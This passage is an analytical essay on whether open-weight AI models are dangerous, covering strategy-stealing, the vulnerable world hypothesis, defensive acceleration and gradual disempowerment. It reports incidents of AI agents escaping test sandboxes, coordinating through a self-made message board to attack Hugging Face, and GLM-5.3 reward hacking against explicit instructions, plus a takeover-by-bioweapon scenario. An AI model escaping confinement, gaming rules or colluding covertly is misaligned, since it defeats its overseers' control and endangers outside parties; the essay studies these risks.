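Suppose a misaligned AI controls 1 percent of the world's resources, and people with aligned AI control the other 99 percent. The people can be divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. Whatever the AI does to gain influence, each group can do something similar. By symmetry, each group should end up with about as much influence as the AI, so people keep 99 percent of the total. Christiano uses "influence" to mean the flexible kind, such as money or computing power, which can be used for almost any purpose.

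The name comes from mathematics. In some two-player games, an extra move never hurts, so the second player can't have a winning strategy. If one existed, the first player could make any opening move and then use it. The proof shows that a good strategy exists without identifying it. Likewise, the aligned side needs only some equally good option and doesn't have to copy the other side's moves.

Open weights fit the starting conditions fairly well. A copy of Kimi K3 needs a server with eight of Nvidia's best chips. A company with 100,000 such chips could run 12,500 copies, while a misaligned model that had seized 80 could run ten. The company could also train a better model, which people who only download weights can't do.

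The argument still depends on aligned systems being as good at gaining influence as misaligned ones, and on people letting them try. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai objected that an AI that respects its user's wishes will also respect the user's mistakes. A user may reject a subtle plan because they can't follow it, and a misaligned AI has no such user to persuade. Christiano replied that people needn't approve every step. They could ask the AI to make money and keep it under their control, leaving the method to the AI. But he shared a related worry that people might hand their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Open models make that mistake easy, since a company can put one in charge of its accounts without asking anyone's permission.

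The assumption fails most badly when destruction is easier than protection. If a misaligned AI could kill most people with an engineered virus, people could "steal" the strategy only by releasing a virus themselves, which would gain them nothing. The useful counterpart to a surprise attack is to destroy the attacker first, and for that they would have to know it existed. A large share of the world's resources is then much less reassuring. If misaligned systems make $k$ independent attempts and each has a chance $q$ of causing a catastrophe, the chance of escaping all of them is

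$$(1-q)^k.$$

If each attempt independently has a probability $q$ of 1 percent of succeeding, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is $(1-q)^{100}$, or about 37 percent. The aligned side's 99 percent share of resources isn't in this formula, so it helps only if people use it to make attempts rarer or less likely to succeed.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom developed the general form of this problem in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Every ball drawn so far has been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could build a nuclear bomb from common materials. Out of billions of people, a few would do it, and cities could not survive.

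His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states can't reliably prevent secret crimes, no authority can solve the hardest global problems, and people's motives vary enormously. He thought the world might need extremely effective preventive policing to survive a black ball that anyone could use, which could mean watching everyone all the time. He didn't claim that the hypothesis was true, and he recognised that such surveillance could make tyranny permanent.

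In the urn comparison, an open model that could guide anyone to a devastating weapon would be a black ball, and nobody could put it back. A misaligned model would be worse, because each copy could be another actor with unusual aims. Alexander's six months would then help only if people used them to remove the vulnerability or stop the open release. But the comparison is not evidence that such a model is coming. The laboratory trial of novices with AI found no clear uplift, though it used models from 2025.

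### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Buterin accepts that the world is vulnerable but rejects surveillance by a single dominant power as the remedy. His alternative, "d/acc", is to speed up the development of technologies that favour defence and can be spread widely. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. He thinks defence should mostly protect potential victims ("armor the sheep") rather than hunt down attackers.

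Buterin applied the idea to *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its bad ending, the leading AI quietly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and then triggers them. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains enormous powers in the scenario while everyone else's defences hardly change, even though cancer is cured by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories, the second strongest can put air filters and sensors in buildings.

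Buterin estimates that cleaner air would cut transmission of airborne disease fourfold, telling people immediately that they are infected would cut it threefold, and stronger immune defences would cut it 1.5-fold. Together, these would make an 18-fold reduction. In a population without immunity, a person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others, so an 18-fold reduction would bring that to one or fewer, and the number of cases would stop growing. But Buterin's overall range is 10- to 20-fold, and measles would still spread after a 10-fold reduction. The factors may also overlap, since an office air filter does not reduce transmission from an infected person who has already gone home.

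In computer security, he expects defenders to win in the end because developers will be able to find the bugs in critical software before they release it. He wants people to protect themselves against manipulation with a local AI that is loyal to them and can examine what a stronger AI tells them. None of this works, he says, if the leading AI controls every local police force or army, can hack all the defences at once, or dominates what people read so completely that nobody bothers to defend themselves.

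Buterin doesn't need defence to succeed every time. He thinks a good chance of even partial failure would deter an AI that is already powerful. If its present position is worth $V$ to it, a successful takeover $W$ and a failed one nothing, it gains from attacking only when the chance of success $p$ satisfies

$$pW > V.$$

An AI that already had 80 percent of what it wanted would need a better than 80 percent chance of success to justify risking it all for the rest. Deterrence works much less well on a stray copy of an open model, which has almost nothing to lose, so defences have to stop those copies.

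He concludes only that opposing open weights becomes riskier, because defence is hopeless precisely when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He wouldn't speed up frontier AI just because the result was open, he still wants superintelligence to arrive later, and he calls his own arguments speculative. They are most persuasive about a single runaway leader. He says less about how quickly a city would install the filters, which requires money and permission that an attacker doesn't need.

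### Whether closed systems are under control

Alexander's hopeful case requires closed models to be aligned, but in the summer of 2026 their makers disclosed behaviour that counts against their being so. Engadget's *Chinese AI model Moonshot Kimi K3 also escaped its testing environment* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta admitted that models had left supposedly isolated test environments. It attributes those escapes to an error by Irregular, the company that later tested GLM-5.3, but says the agents behind the Hugging Face attack got out by exploiting a flaw in OpenAI's systems. OpenAI employees told the Black Hat security conference that the agents had worked together through a message board they set up inside the company's network, and that their posts there led to the attack.

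These incidents fell far short of a takeover. The tests involved unreleased models or models with lowered safeguards, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for solutions to their test problems. But alignment researchers have long worried about this pattern, in which a system pursues an ordinary goal by means its makers would have forbidden. The companies had not aligned the agents well enough to prevent this, or confined them well enough to keep it from mattering.

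For now, the world is closer to Alexander's pessimistic case. The lead still has some value, because people can learn from a closed model's abilities without fully trusting it. Hugging Face's staff got useful help from GLM-5.2, which nobody had shown to be aligned either. But people can't yet leave the warning and planning to the closed models.

### How open models behaved in tests

Irregular explicitly told GLM-5.3 not to output memorised code. Pogorelec reports that the model repeatedly did so anyway, word for word, and used the code to reach correct answers. Irregular calls this reward hacking, in which a system breaks the rules to get a result that earns credit. If developers reward such answers during training, they may teach the model to ignore instructions.

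Disobedience may not be the whole explanation, because a model might be unable to tell code it recalls from code it has worked out. Pogorelec also doesn't mention any closed model that was given the same ban. The result is a good reason not to trust GLM-5.3 to follow important restrictions, but it can't show that open models are less obedient than closed ones.

In August, Kimi K3 escaped a test environment after finding that it could reach the internet, and looked up the answers on GitHub, according to Business Standard's *Kimi K3 Sandbox Escape Reignites Open AI Models Debate*. The American company Frontier Security was testing the model's defensive skills in an environment built on software from Britain's AISI. Frontier Security blamed the model's lack of guardrails, while AISI blamed the way the company had set up the environment, as Callahan reports for the news site Forkast. Both explanations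 can be right, since either a well-built environment or a well-aligned model would have prevented the escape.

According to The Straits Times' *China’s top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*, Kimi K3 attacked nobody, whereas the American models in the earlier incidents had hacked outside institutions. This is weak evidence that Kimi K3 is better behaved, because the companies had given their own models different tasks and fewer safeguards. The clearer difference is that OpenAI can retrain its model or stop running it, but Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3. Irregular advises organisations to test how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it wider access, and to monitor its reasoning as well as its results. Each user of an open model has to do this testing and monitoring themselves.

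How much harm an escaped copy could do depends on how capable it is. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In 41 exploit-building tasks, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so in about 20.

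Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, and UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended organisations autonomously if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. An average understates what many copies could do. If each attempt independently had a 10 percent chance of success, 22 attempts would have a 90 percent chance of at least one success. However, the simulated network had no defenders, and real defenders might notice the first few failed attempts.

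### Why many competing systems may not protect people

Altman hoped in 2015 that many people's AIs would contain those of the occasional bad actor. Christiano's symmetry argument and Buterin's balance of power support a similar hope. All three concern stopping one system or group from seizing control. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without anyone seizing it.

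Kulveit and colleagues start from two ways in which people influence the economy, culture and the state: deliberately, through votes, purchases and strikes, and simply by being needed. Wages make up about 60 percent of American national income and consumer spending about 70 percent of the economy's output, so companies have to attract workers and please customers. Like Drago and Laine, Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose the influence that comes from being needed once AI does the work. People's deliberate influence would weaken too, because they would have less money and fewer ways to withhold cooperation.

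Nothing in this requires a misaligned model. Kulveit and colleagues point out that the drift can continue while every AI system does what its user asks. Competition drives it, because a firm that insists on human checks loses business to one that doesn't. Suppose firms without such checks begin with 1 percent of an industry and grow 20 percentage points a year faster than the rest, at continuously compounded rates. Their share $s$ then follows

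$$\frac{s}{1-s}=\frac{1}{99}\,e^{0.2t},$$

and they have half the industry after about 23 years and 90 percent after about 34. The figures are invented, but a small, lasting advantage is enough.

Their argument isn't about open weights, but it implies that even if everyone owned a capable model and no single company could dictate terms, each owner would still be under pressure to let the model decide more. Wide distribution would increase the number of competitors, and cheap models would make it easier to replace staff. Owning a model may not preserve the owner's influence either. Kulveit and colleagues cite the English landed aristocracy, which lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position.

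One of their proposed remedies does suit open models: AI delegates that represent a person's interests faithfully and can keep up with the competition. This is close to Buterin's idea of loyal local AI. A company would find it harder to turn a delegate against its owner if the delegate ran on the owner's machine. The delegate would still have to be aligned, and it would need something to bargain with.

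The forecast is also open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while employers still needed people for much of their work, workers would keep some bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues themselves think people can still intervene, though they know of no concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

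### If the lag changes

Alexander's argument depends on open models lagging behind closed ones. He says the gap has been about six months for several years, but AISI's estimates of the gap in hacking ability fell from 6–10 months to 4–7 months. If open models caught up, closed ones could give no advance warning. If a thief published a frontier model's weights, closed models would immediately lose their lead over that model.

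The capability gap between open models and the leading ones could also grow even if open models stay six months behind. If AI begins to speed up its own development and the length of tasks it can complete doubles every two months instead of every four, the leading models would handle tasks 8 times as long as open models can, instead of 2.8 times. Defenders would then have to fit far more preparation into the same six months, and people can't do most of that work any faster.

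Buterin's argument depends on the lag staying short. He and his interviewer at 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, discussed a sudden leap in technology, after which the discoverer might find every further improvement before anyone else. Rivals might then no longer "roughly stay within sight of each other in the race". Measures that hold open models back, such as better defences against distillation, therefore lengthen the warning time Alexander counts on but weaken the balance of power Buterin counts on.

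Strategy stealing depends less on how far open models lag behind the frontier than on who owns the chips. Misaligned copies that matched the frontier would still have little influence if they ran on a thousandth of the world's computing power and couldn't destroy what they didn't control. If they could destroy it, a longer lag would only postpone the danger unless people used the time to build defences. Gradual disempowerment doesn't depend on the lag, because firms would face the same pressure to replace people whether the best model was open or closed.
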